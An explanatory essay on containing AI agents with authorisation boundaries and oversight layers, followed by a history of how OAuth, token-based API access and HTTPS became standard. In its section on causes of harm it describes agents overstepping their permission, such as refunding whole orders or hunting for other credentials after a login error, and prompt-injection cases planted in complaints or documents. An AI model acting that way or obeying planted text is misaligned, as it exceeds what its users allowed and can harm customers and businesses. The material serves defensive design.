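# Authorisation boundaries and oversight layers for AI agents in production: how a security practice becomes standard

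## What are an authorisation boundary and an oversight layer?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It can send an email, edit a file or move money itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) lists an agent's components as a language model, tools, credentials that give access to other systems, and an objective. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), emphasises independence and describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision".

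Companies that deploy agents have two main ways of containing them. An authorisation boundary, enforced outside the model, limits which systems and data an agent can access and which actions it can take. An oversight layer checks the agent's decisions before they take effect, records what it does, and provides ways to stop or undo its actions.

Authorisation boundaries and oversight layers both act on the tool call, which is an agent's request to take one action, such as running a command or calling an API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one program accepts from others). The software that hosts the model gives it a list of tools and their descriptions. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as an order number and an amount. The host runs the request and returns the result to the model, which may then pick another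 tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

In this loop, the model writes a request instead of accessing the payments system or the mail server directly. Other software then carries out the request or refuses it.

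### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation decides whether that requester may do this particular thing. People often confuse the two, which is a serious mistake with agents, because a system can identify exactly which agent is requesting a refund without establishing whether anyone wanted that refund. Surapani and colleagues write that the model proposes an action and the surrounding system still has to authorise it.

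Software usually proves that it has been granted access by presenting a string called a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard account, specifies how one service lets another act for a user. In its example, a user wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she gives the printing service her password. The printing service can then read everything in her account, and she can shut it out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other service she gave it to. With OAuth, she logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token with its own expiry date and scope, which is the set of actions and resources the token covers.

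An API key is a cruder token, often with no expiry date. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that API keys do not prove identity, since anyone who obtains the string can use it, and that they give broad, unscoped access. The warning about identity holds generally, but not all keys give broad access. Some companies issue keys with narrower permissions, as the refund example below shows.

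Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that an agent should have the minimum access for its current task, and that the limit should change as the task changes. Parkinson and colleagues show how far a normal set-up falls short of this. A coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, needs two read-only tools. A token of the older, broad type gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Ordinary software does no better. The same paper cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

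### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent. It may read orders and issue refunds of up to 50 pounds, but larger refunds need a person.

The quickest way to build the agent is to give it the secret key for the whole payments account. *Restricted API keys*, from the documentation of the payments company Stripe, explains that any person or agent with this key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. An agent meant only to refund broken mugs could then refund a 4,000-pound order, charge a customer or pay out the shop's balance. It may never do so, but the shop would be relying entirely on the model's judgement. An instruction in the agent's prompt such as "never refund more than 50 pounds" isn't an authorisation boundary, because the model could still fail to follow it.

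A restricted key is a better start. The shop selects None, Read or Write for each type of resource, so it can allow Write on refunds and None on payouts. It can also give the agent a separate read-only login for the order database. The key's three settings cannot limit the amount of a refund, so Write permission covers a refund of 5,000 pounds as well as one of 5 pounds.

The 50-pound limit therefore has to be set somewhere else. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how a shop can do this with an approval rule, which requires a designated reviewer to approve any refund above the limit. When the agent attempts a refund of 80 pounds, Stripe returns an error and files an approval request. If the reviewer agrees, the refund goes through automatically. If nobody answers within 14 days, the request expires. In this example, the key's permissions and the database login make up the authorisation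 boundary, while the approval rule and the record of who approved what belong to the oversight layer.

The rule still applies to each refund separately, so a hundred refunds of 49 pounds would cost the shop 4,900 pounds without a person seeing any of them. Stripe also lets a rule count requests over a period, and a careful shop would combine the two conditions ("over 50 pounds, or more than 20 refunds in an hour"). The general problem is harder, because small permitted actions can add up across several tools and agents. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulation as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

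### Why agents strain the old rules

An ordinary program could do the same job. It would issue the refund if the order was under 30 days old and the amount was at most 50 pounds, and otherwise open a ticket for a human. Anyone who read the code could list every kind of request the program would ever make, and the shop could permit exactly those.

Nobody can write that list for the agent. Faced with a complaint about a late parcel, it might check the order, read the courier's tracking page, refund the postage, or cancel the customer's subscription because the customer sounded unhappy. Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that this breaks a sixty-year-old assumption in access control that trusted code fixes the set of requests in advance. An agent "writes its own program", so the access it needs depends on a plan it has not yet chosen when the shop issues the token.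 Ibrahim and Li (2026) raise the same problem with OAuth in *Overlaying Governance*, since scopes are fixed beforehand and the agent then comes up with actions that nobody listed. Booth and colleagues put an open question to the public about how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Agents also use access they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

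Wei and Xiong call this a generational transition, while NIST treats most of the trouble as the same identity problems that security staff have faced for decades, now at greater speed and scale. Both views have some merit, but an agent's unpredictability matters less for some limits than for others. The shop can require a human to approve any refund above 50 pounds without foreseeing how the agent will handle a complaint, because that limit applies to the result, whatever plan the agent follows. The agent's unpredictability does make it difficult to list the exact tools and records needed for a particular complaint, as was possible with ordinary code.

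Wei and Xiong base their proposal on this distinction. They would define an agent's authority as a set of permitted effects, such as spending up to 50 dollars, and check each tool call against it. They point out that permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. Their model is so far only formal, with proofs but no measurements from deployed systems, and its main guarantee holds only if someone has correctly listed all the effects a call to each tool can have. That is easy for a refund but close to hopeless for a tool that runs arbitrary commands on a server, at least without a sandbox around it.

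### Three causes of harm

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, sorts the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. Three of these reasons cover most of what a company deploying agents has to plan for.

An agent that understands what the user wants and is trying to help can still do more than the user would have approved. For example, a customer asks for a refund for one cracked plate, and the agent refunds the whole order and cancels the next delivery. Anthropic notes that such cases are tricky to catch because the action looks like sensible problem-solving, even though it goes beyond what was permitted. In one of its examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials.

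An agent can also misjudge what an action affects. It might mistake a live account for a test account, or treat two customers with the same surname as one person. Being more careful about the user's wishes would not help much, since the agent already believes it is following them.

Prompt injection is different in kind, because it involves an attacker. The term means text planted in material an agent reads in order to redirect its actions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes it as untrusted text that enters an AI system and tries to override its instructions. A support agent is an awkward case, since reading messages from strangers is its job. A complaint might contain a line claiming that a manager has already approved a full refund on every order this year. Wei and Xiong give an office version. A user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, and a document the agent reads along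 the way contains an instruction to copy in Bob. If the agent's permission is simply to send mail, the copy goes out. If the permission names Alice and the check looks at the recipient, the copy fails, however thoroughly the text has fooled the model. (Had the user approved both Alice and Bob as recipients, the planted line could still steer the summary to Bob.)

Simon Willison, a software developer, made a coarser distinction on his blog in August 2026, between accidental damage and prompt injection, and wrote that injection worried him more. That seems right for any agent that reads outside material, because an attacker can look for the most damaging call the agent can make and try again after a failure, whereas accidental damage is untargeted.

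Anthropic also lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, as a cause, but said when it published the post in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Its answer to all of these causes is to block the action. A key without payout permission does stop a payout, whatever led the agent to attempt it. The cause matters more for actions that the key allows, because a 45-pound refund that the customer never asked for looks exactly like one that the shop owes.

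### The parts of an oversight layer

Six components come up again and again, and most deployments use only some of them.

- A policy check is a fixed rule, applied by ordinary code, that allows or refuses a tool call, such as a ceiling of 50 pounds on refunds.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can touch, so it serves as part of the authorisation boundary as well.
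- A reviewer model is a second AI model that judges a tool call before it runs, for example by asking whether the customer's messages support this refund.
- An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse a tool call, and in OpenAI's tools for developers the agent's run pauses until that person answers.
- A log records what the agent did, with whose authority, and who approved it.
- Undo covers whatever lets the company reverse an action, such as restoring a deleted record from a backup, though nothing can recall customer data once it has gone to a stranger.

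### Five degrees of obligation

A company can have all of these components available and use none of them, so the strength of the pressure to use them matters in practice. That pressure has five levels.

An optional feature is the weakest of these. Stripe recommends restricted keys, especially for agents, but a new account still comes with a secret key that has unrestricted API access, which a hurried developer can use instead.

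The next type is a default that the user can switch off. Stripe's *API keys* explains that a developer can tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. Approval rules for refunds, payouts and other risky actions then apply to that key automatically, though the shop can edit or delete them. Tagging is itself optional, and the rules don't apply to untagged keys.

A practice is expected when customers, colleagues, insurers or courts treat its absence as a fault, even if no document requires it. Keeping passwords private is a familiar example, but an expectation can fail to carry over to a new setting. Security staff have long told people not to share passwords, yet NIST finds that giving an agent one's own login has quickly become common.

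A named party sets and enforces a contractual requirement. For example, a payments company could make human approval of large refunds a condition of service and close the account of a shop that ignored the condition. A legal duty binds the shop whether or not it signed anything, and a regulator or a court enforces it.

Official guidance can contribute to any of these degrees, since a contract or a judge may refer to it, but guidance for agents is still at an early stage. In November 2026, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed the project's status as soliciting comments. The centre now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where it used to write "AI". A practice doesn't have to go through the degrees in order, because a large customer can demand by contract something that few engineers yet expect of one another.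 The question is how a practice reaches the first four degrees when no law requires it.

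## How did API authentication become standard practice?

Engineers now expect a program that calls an API to identify itself with its own token or key rather than a person's password. This shift took from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. Large platforms were mostly responsible for it because they could reject requests from programs that sent passwords.

In the 2000s, many web services answered any program that called them or accepted the same username and password a person would type into the website. Twitter did both. Any program could read the public timeline, but to post, a program sent the account's username and password with its request, a method called HTTP Basic authentication. Twitter's *Tracing traffic through our stack*, a 2010 engineering post, notes that a developer could tweet this way with a single typed command.

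A site that wanted to print someone's photos from another site, or post to their feed there, asked for their password to that other site and logged in as them. This was the easiest way to get started, as Singletary wrote for Twitter in *On the demise of basic authentication* (2010), but it became known as "the password anti-pattern" because of its dangers.

### Why shared passwords were dangerous, and why they lasted

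A customer who shares a password with a photo-printing service gives it full access to their account. Hardt explains that the service also has to store the password for later use, typically as readable text, so a break-in at even the smallest app exposes every account whose password it holds. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor to the current standard, also mentions password reuse. Many people use the same password elsewhere, so a leak from a printing site may open unrelated accounts.

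Developers kept asking users for their passwords partly because the alternatives were worse for developers. The programmer who writes as claylo recalls that in 2007 encrypting web traffic took a lot of computing time and money. HTTP Basic was simple but insecure, and the more secure HTTP Digest was too complex. Incentives probably mattered too, because a developer who asked for passwords had a working product the same day, and users and the platform suffered most of the harm if the passwords leaked.

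### From company schemes to OAuth

By the middle of the decade, a few large companies had built better schemes for their own services, including Google's AuthSub and others at Amazon and Flickr. A user approved an app on the site that held the data, and the app received its own credential. Because each scheme was different, a developer who wanted to work with several sites had to learn several schemes.

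Laughing Meme's *Flickr, Twitter, OAuth* (2009) is a first-hand account of how OAuth came out of this. Its author, who had already implemented Google's and Amazon's schemes, wanted to send photos from Flickr to Twitter without asking for Twitter passwords. One night he and some collaborators went through the existing schemes, picked out the smallest set of features that would be compatible with them, and wrote half a page that became the first draft. Experts in security and usability then revised it publicly. According to *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010), version 1.0 was stable by October 2007 and was revised in June 2009. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the protocol as an informational document in April 2010.

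The OAuth standard described a practice several companies already followed. Some developers had also begun to care about it before anyone required them to. When the link between Flickr and Twitter launched in mid-2009, people praised it for using OAuth and not asking for their Twitter password.

OAuth 2.0 followed in October 2012. It isn't compatible with the first version and shares few details with it, but the basic idea is the same.

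### One exchange, step by step

The printing service first registers with the photo site, giving a return address and receiving its own identifier and secret. The exchange Hardt specifies for this kind of service then runs as follows.

1. **Request.** A customer clicks a button to print from her albums. The printing service sends her browser to the photo site's authorisation server, along with its identifier, its return address, the scope it wants (say, reading photos) and a random value.
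2. **Consent.** She logs in on the photo site's side and agrees or refuses. The printing service never sees her password.
3. **Code.** The server sends her browser back to the return address with a short code and the same random value. The printing service checks that the value matches, to make sure that the reply belongs to a request it started. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends a life of ten minutes at most.
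4. **Token.** The printing service sends the code straight to the server, together with its own secret. The server checks that it issued the code to this particular service and returns a token. It may add a refresh token, which the service can later exchange for a new token when the first expires.
5. **Scoped call.** The printing service attaches the token to its request for the photos. The photo site checks that the token is still valid and covers reading photos. An attempt to delete an album with the same token should fail.
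6. **Revocation.** The customer can later remove the printing service in her account settings, without changing her password.

The code keeps the token out of the browser, where it could end up in the history or be exposed to other software. A stolen code is of little use without the printing service's secret.

Hardt's specification also allowed two shortcuts. The "implicit grant" skipped the code and passed the token through the browser. The "password grant" still let an app collect the user's password, but the app exchanged it for a token and so didn't have to store it. Hardt limited the password grant to apps that the user had strong reason to trust, such as part of a device's operating system.

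### Twitter ends password access

For a while Twitter accepted both passwords and OAuth. The Next Web's *Twitter has 4 important announcements today* (2009) reported that outside developers had 50,000 registered applications that December, up from one in 2007. The same month, Twitter said that it would stop supporting passwords (eWeek, *Twitter Turns to OAuth for Application Authentication*). It first set the deadline at 30 June 2010, then extended it by two months (Penn, *Twitpocalypse postponed to August 31, 2010*), which gave developers a little under nine months in all.

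Twitter moved from passwords to OAuth partly to protect users and partly for its own benefit. With passwords, Twitter's engineers could see which user had sent a request but not which application. OAuth tied each action to both, which helped the engineers find faulty software, judge whether traffic was malicious, and plan capacity.

Twitter phased out password access to its API gradually over the last weeks. In *Twitter API & the Basic Auth Shutdown*, Singletary (2010) told developers that programs using passwords could make 150 read requests an hour, and that this limit would fall by 15 every weekday from 17 August. Twitter also switched password access off for ten minutes at a time as a test. Singletary acknowledged that the move "significantly increases the difficulty" of working with the API.

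On 31 August an engineer ran the command that ended Twitter's support for basic authentication. Gwibber, a program that displayed Twitter feeds on Ubuntu computers, stopped updating. In a bug report, *Twitter dropping support for basic auth*, VanDine told users to add their accounts again while they waited for a fix. Hobbyists had a harder time. One man who posted through home-made scripts complained under Singletary's announcement that Twitter's email had reached him two days after the change. Another developer replied that there had been plenty of notice, which was true for anyone who followed the developer mailing list. A third posted about ten lines of code that solved the problem, and the first man was happy by the next morning. Someone else with an events calendar was still stuck two days later.

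Twitter made exceptions, including one for its own Android app. The programmer nelhage (2010) showed that old versions of the app could still log in with passwords, and so could any program that added the app's label to its requests. Desktop programs could apply to exchange a login for a token without opening a browser, as described in Twitter's *What's up with OAuth?*. Most users could still access the separate streaming service with a password until 2013, according to Twitter's *API v1 Retirement*.

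### GitHub and Microsoft follow a decade later

GitHub had two kinds of password access to close. *Deprecating password authentication* (2020), a notice published that February, gave API users nine months, until 13 November, to stop using passwords. It scheduled "brownouts" on two days in September and October, with two three-hour periods each day when passwords would fail. These were meant to set off alarms at companies that had forgotten some old script, since a failure reaches people whom an email doesn't.

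The second change affected Git, the tool that developers use to fetch and upload code. GitHub's *Token authentication requirements for API and Git operations* (2020) announced the plan in July, and its *Token authentication requirements for Git operations* (2020), published in December, set the date as 13 August 2021, just over a year after the first warning. The change affected command-line users and any service that fetched code with a password. GitHub's own desktop program needed no change.

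Toolmakers also had to update their software. In *A more secure GitHub Experience*, Rios (2020) warned users of Microsoft's Visual Studio that password-based Git helpers could no longer log in or create tokens once the API change took effect. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, planned to release an update on 10 November, three days before the cut-off.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, took much longer. ThreatDown's *Microsoft will disable Basic authentication* (2022) dates the first announcement to 20 September 2019. In February 2021 Microsoft postponed the change for any protocol that a customer was still using but continued to disable unused ones, according to its *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2021). Later that year it set 1 October 2022 as the date for the change, three years after the first announcement.

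Microsoft's *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022) reported in May that many customers still relied on passwords. By September, millions of users had moved away from them, but some use remained. Microsoft still began turning off password access in October, choosing customer organisations at random and giving each seven days' warning. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft To End Basic Authentication for Exchange Online in October* (2022) noted that no exceptions would be available after that month. Old email programs would show an error about a bad username or password, even when the password was correct.

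Customers' administrators did most of the work. They had to find every old program that still logged in with a password, including some that few people would think of as email software. In *Exchange Online Basic authentication is going away* (2022), Microsoft told companies using Dynamics 365, its sales and customer-service software, to check how that system fetched their mail.

All three companies owned their servers, so they could refuse passwords without first persuading every developer. Developers who disagreed could only update their programs or leave. Tokens went from an optional feature to a condition of service, and programs that still used passwords stopped working on the day of the cutoff. The platforms also had a replacement ready before they stopped accepting passwords. They gave between nine months and three years' notice, and the difference seems to reflect what was at stake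 for their customers, since a broken Twitter script is a nuisance but a business can't work without its email.

### Eran Hammer's objections

Eran Hammer resigned as lead author of OAuth 2.0 in the summer of 2012, shortly before it became a standard, and removed his name from it. He had led the work on OAuth for over five years and had edited the first version under the name Hammer-Lahav. In his resignation post, which Financial Cryptography reproduces in part, he called OAuth 2.0 "a bad protocol" and the biggest disappointment of his career.

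Hammer's security objection was that OAuth 2.0 dropped signatures. Under OAuth 1.0, an app used a secret to sign its requests, so an eavesdropper who copied a token could not make new requests with it. OAuth 2.0's usual token works for whoever holds it, and only the connection's encryption keeps it from being copied in transit. In the excerpts that Sporny (2012) circulated in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, Hammer predicted "major security failures in the next couple of years".

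He also thought that large companies had taken over the committee and filled the standard with options for their own needs, making it worse for web developers who wanted something simple that worked everywhere. Bray (2012), who worked at Google, partly agreed. He found the corporate requirements baffling and doubted that code written for Google's version would work with Facebook's. But he thought the core was sound because it worked for a huge number of programs, came with ready-made libraries, and got rid of passwords. A reader, James Roper, answered that Google was a poor test because developers would write whatever software its APIs needed, while a start-up depended on a standard that worked without extra effort.

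Hammer was right about compatibility. Hardt concedes in the published text that the specification on its own is likely to produce "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations", and he leaves the fix to later documents.

The record on security is more mixed. *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, Goland's reply to an earlier version of Hammer's case, argues that OAuth 2.0 already dealt with the attacks Hammer listed, but allows that a second line of defence behind encryption was worth discussing. Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook* describes one failure, in which a researcher, Egor Homakov, obtained Facebook credentials meant for apps that a user had already approved. His attack also needed a bug in the Chrome browser, so it wasn't purely a failure of the protocol.

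The IETF spent the following years tightening the rules. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, report that attackers still exploit known weaknesses in how companies implement OAuth. They forbid the password grant and advise against the implicit grant in most cases. They also recommend tokens that work only for the app that received them, which restores some of the protection Hammer regretted losing. That December, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) were drafting advice on newer threats in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*. OAuth 2.1, which is meant to combine all this in one document and drop the insecure features, was still a draft in September 2026.

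OAuth 2.0 spread anyway. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it "became the standard for API protection", and banks and health services now use it too. Hammer had partly expected this, since he also predicted that it would be "another hated protocol you are stuck with". Evidently, a security practice can become standard without being elegant or even finished if the largest platforms require it.

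### What did not become standard

OAuth supports fine-grained permissions but doesn't require anyone to define them. Under Hardt's specification, each server defines its own scopes, an app may omit the scope from its request, and the server may ignore all or part of the requested scope as long as it reports what it granted. A service can therefore follow the standard while offering a single scope that covers everything.

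Twitter's early version of OAuth came close to that. In January 2009, Willison quoted a comment that an app with both read and write access could do most of the harm a user might worry about, whether or not it used a token. A month later, a Twitter engineer told a developer that the company had no plans to make tokens expire (Sanford, 2009, *OAuth Documentation Preview*).

The official advice is still less strict about limiting a token's privileges. In IETF documents, "MUST" is an obligation, whereas "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reason. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that apps MUST NOT use the password grant, but that a token's privileges SHOULD be limited to the minimum its purpose needs.

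The same gap shows up in the flaws that security staff worry about. According to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, started a separate list for APIs in 2019 because so many companies had begun to rely on them. "Broken object level authorization" ranked first that year (*API 01:2019 — Broken object level authorization*) and again when OWASP revised the list in 2023.

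*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of an API that returns a shop's financial information. The owner of shop 1 logs in properly, changes "shop1" to "shop2" in the request, and receives another shop's accounts. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Level Authorization?* attributes the flaw to checks that cover the function but not the object. In this example, the API checks whether the caller may look up financial information, but not whether the caller may see that particular shop's.

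The table in WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10* has two more authorisation failures in the top five. The third-ranked risk is that an API lets a caller see or change individual fields that should be off limits, and the fifth is that it lets ordinary users call functions reserved for others. Broken authentication ranks second, so companies haven't solved that problem either. The list ranks risks and does not count how many APIs have each flaw. Still, an attacker can swap shop numbers only because the API accepts the login and then checks too little.

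The most likely explanation is that the two checks take different kinds of work. A company can buy or download a component that verifies tokens and put it in front of every API it runs. No such component comes with the rules for which invoices belong to which shop, so the company's own programmers have to write them and remember to apply them each time they add a feature. Hardt and colleagues say one advantage of OAuth is that a server can rely on the access recorded in a token instead of working out the policy for every request. This works if the token names the shop, but if it only grants access to "financial information", the server still has to check which shop's invoices the caller may see.

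Leaked credentials show how much else remained optional. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets, such as API keys and passwords, in code that people uploaded publicly to GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software that finds such leaks, so it has an interest in large numbers, and part of the growth comes from people uploading more code. Public uploads rose by 43% in 2025, so leaks per upload fell slightly. However, GitGuardian also found that since 2021 leaked secrets had grown by 152%, from about 11 million, while the number of public developers had grown by 98%.

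Keys for AI services were among the fastest-growing leaks, up 81% to 1,275,105. Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol contained a further 24,008 secrets, according to daily.dev's summary, *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* (2026).

Of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022, 64% still hadn't been revoked in 2026. A token set to expire after an hour, or even a year, would have stopped working long before then, even if nobody had noticed the leak. These figures don't measure how much each leaked key could do.

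## Why did some security practices spread while others stalled?

Soon after Twitter made outside developers stop using passwords in 2010, it launched a new version of its own website that left most traffic unencrypted. The programmer Eric Butler complained about the contrast in codebutler's *Firesheep* (2010), a blog post announcing a tool for hijacking other people's accounts. Twitter had the engineers to fix both problems, but after forcing the password change on other companies, it put off the encryption it would have had to pay for itself.

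Four other practices spread to very different degrees. Encryption of web traffic (HTTPS) went from rare to nearly universal. Databases that once shipped without a password later got safer defaults, but thousands of old installations stayed open. Few people added a second step to their login until platforms and insurers required it. DNSSEC, which protects domain name lookups against forgery, has had a published standard since 1997 and still covers only a small part of the web.

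### Who pays when security fails

The classic explanation for such differences is economic. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson concludes that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails.

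He borrows a second example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might happily spend 100 dollars on software that protects their own machine, but would hardly spend one dollar to stop that machine being used to attack Amazon. Varian proposed charging the network operators that carry the attack traffic, since they could put pressure on their customers.

Software makers have a further reason to neglect security. A platform needs developers to write programs for it, because those programs attract customers, who attract more developers. Mandatory security makes the developers' work harder, so Anderson considers it rational for a company in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", even though this annoys users of the first two versions.

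Buyers can't easily correct this, because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson uses George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth 3,000 dollars each and 100 bad ones worth 1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer 2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to 1,000. Independent testing could help, but Anderson found that vendors who choose and pay their own evaluator look for the most lenient one.

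His examples help explain why a company might not bother with security, but they are less useful for explaining how a practice spreads once a few companies have adopted it.

### Finding the first adopters

In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) model how users decide whether to adopt a security technology. Every user faces a fixed cost of adopting it and gets a benefit that can only grow as others adopt it. Users can wait to see what others do, so each one adopts only when the benefit exceeds the cost. The initial benefit can be too low for anyone to adopt, even though a large group would gain if all its members adopted together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

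Practices that prove who sent something are harder to spread. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If he knows that Alice signs all her mail, he can throw it away as a forgery. If he doesn't know, he can either accept unsigned mail, in which case the signatures protect him from very little, or reject it and lose touch with everyone who hasn't started signing.

SSH, a secure way to run commands on a remote computer, largely avoided this problem. Its commands closely resembled the insecure ones they replaced. People also used it mostly to reach their own organisation's machines, so a company got nearly the full benefit as soon as it switched, whatever other companies did.

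Where a technology lacks that advantage, Ozment and Schechter offer six ways to get it started. A government can require everyone to use it, or a body with narrower reach can require enough users to adopt it that the rest follow. Designers can bundle it with something early adopters want, or make it useful within a single organisation. Groups can agree to adopt it together, or someone can subsidise the cost.

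### How a small penalty can double adoption

Suppose the cost of a security practice varies between firms, spread evenly from 0 to 10. Adopting it brings a benefit of 2, plus 6 times the share of firms that have already adopted. At first the benefit is 2, so the 20% of firms with costs of 2 or less adopt. Their example raises the benefit to 3.2, and 32% of firms now find it worthwhile. The share climbs to 39%, then 44%, in ever smaller steps. If *x* is the share that has adopted, it stops rising when

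*x* = (2 + 6*x*) / 10,

which gives *x* = 0.5. At that point the benefit is 5, and every firm still outside has a cost above 5.

Half the firms therefore don't adopt, although the group as a whole would do better if they did. If every firm adopted, the benefit would be 8 and the average gain after costs would be 3 per firm, compared with 1.25 when adoption stops at half. But firms with costs above 8 would lose, so they have good reason to resist.

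Now suppose every firm that hasn't adopted faces a penalty of 2. A firm then gains 4 + 6*x* by adopting, including the avoided penalty. From 50%, adoption rises to 70%, 82% and 89%, and approaches 100%, where no firms are left to penalise. Even a penalty of 1 would raise adoption to 75%. Lowering every firm's cost by 2 has the same effect on adoption as the penalty of 2, but someone has to fund the reduction.

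Without the initial benefit of 2, no firm has a reason to go first, so adoption stays at zero, and a penalty of 2 raises it only to 50%. Firms will probably keep the practice after the penalty ends if they only have to pay for it once. If they have to pay every year, those with the highest costs will drop out, the benefit will shrink for the others, and adoption will fall back to half.

Real costs and benefits won't follow such straight lines. Ozment and Schechter use a curve on which each new adopter adds less than the one before. The example still shows why a modest push can have a large effect in one case and a disappointing one in another.

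### HTTPS: lower costs, then warnings

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. It also lets the browser use a certificate, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority, to check that the site is the one named in the address bar. The first push for HTTPS came from Visa and Mastercard, which required online merchants to use it. It became common among shops and banks but didn't spread much further. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

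Many other sites encrypted only the login page. After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a small file called a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. On open wifi, anyone nearby could copy an unencrypted cookie and use the account. Butler's tool, Firesheep, made this easy enough for a casual user. It listed the names and photos of people on the same network, and double-clicking a name logged the attacker in as that person.

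Esguerra, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that security experts had worried about the flaw for years. In a talk that December, Butler and Gallagher (2010) said companies had known about it and ignored it. Firesheep made the harm visible to people outside those groups. Facebook offered its users full HTTPS within about three months and later made it the default, as did Twitter. But a certificate still cost the owner of a small website as much as before.

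*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes et al., 2019) reports that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year certificate covering a single site. Installing one often took an administrator over an hour. A 2013 survey cited in the paper found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were configured correctly, and about a fifth of certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

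Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automatic. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the site's name, installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. The certificates last 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal instead of doing it by hand. They worked in existing browsers from the start because an established authority vouched for them.

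Free certificates alone hadn't been enough. Another authority, StartCom, had given them away for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other, because an organisation can't issue millions of free certificates by hand, and a web-hosting company can't easily automate certificates if it has to arrange a payment for each one. Once certificates were both free and automated, hosting companies could turn on HTTPS for all their customers at once. By 2019, large providers that did this accounted for about a third of the site names using Let's Encrypt, and many of those sites' owners probably never made a decision about encryption.

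HTTPS spread quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that it accounted for roughly 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015, depending on the operating system, and 95–99% by about 2020. ISRG (2025), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, gives lower worldwide figures based on Firefox data, from below 30% to around 80% in about five years.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Let's Encrypt. Its director, Aas, doesn't claim all the credit in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025), and other pressures arrived at about the same time. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists several. Google's search engine gave HTTPS sites a slight advantage, browsers restricted some features to them, and the White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on their websites. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox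 began warning people who typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages.

The effects also seem to differ between large and small sites. Among about 94,000 consistently popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, Aas and colleagues found that 75% had previously bought a certificate elsewhere, so most had changed supplier, whereas most Let's Encrypt users overall were new to HTTPS. Still, Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) noted that most page visits were protected only because a minority of popular sites had adopted HTTPS.

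Let's Encrypt cut the cost of encrypting a site, and browsers penalised unencrypted sites more heavily as fewer of them remained. Chrome later labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that this was a weak measure. Users could miss the label, and it appeared only after their data had crossed the network.

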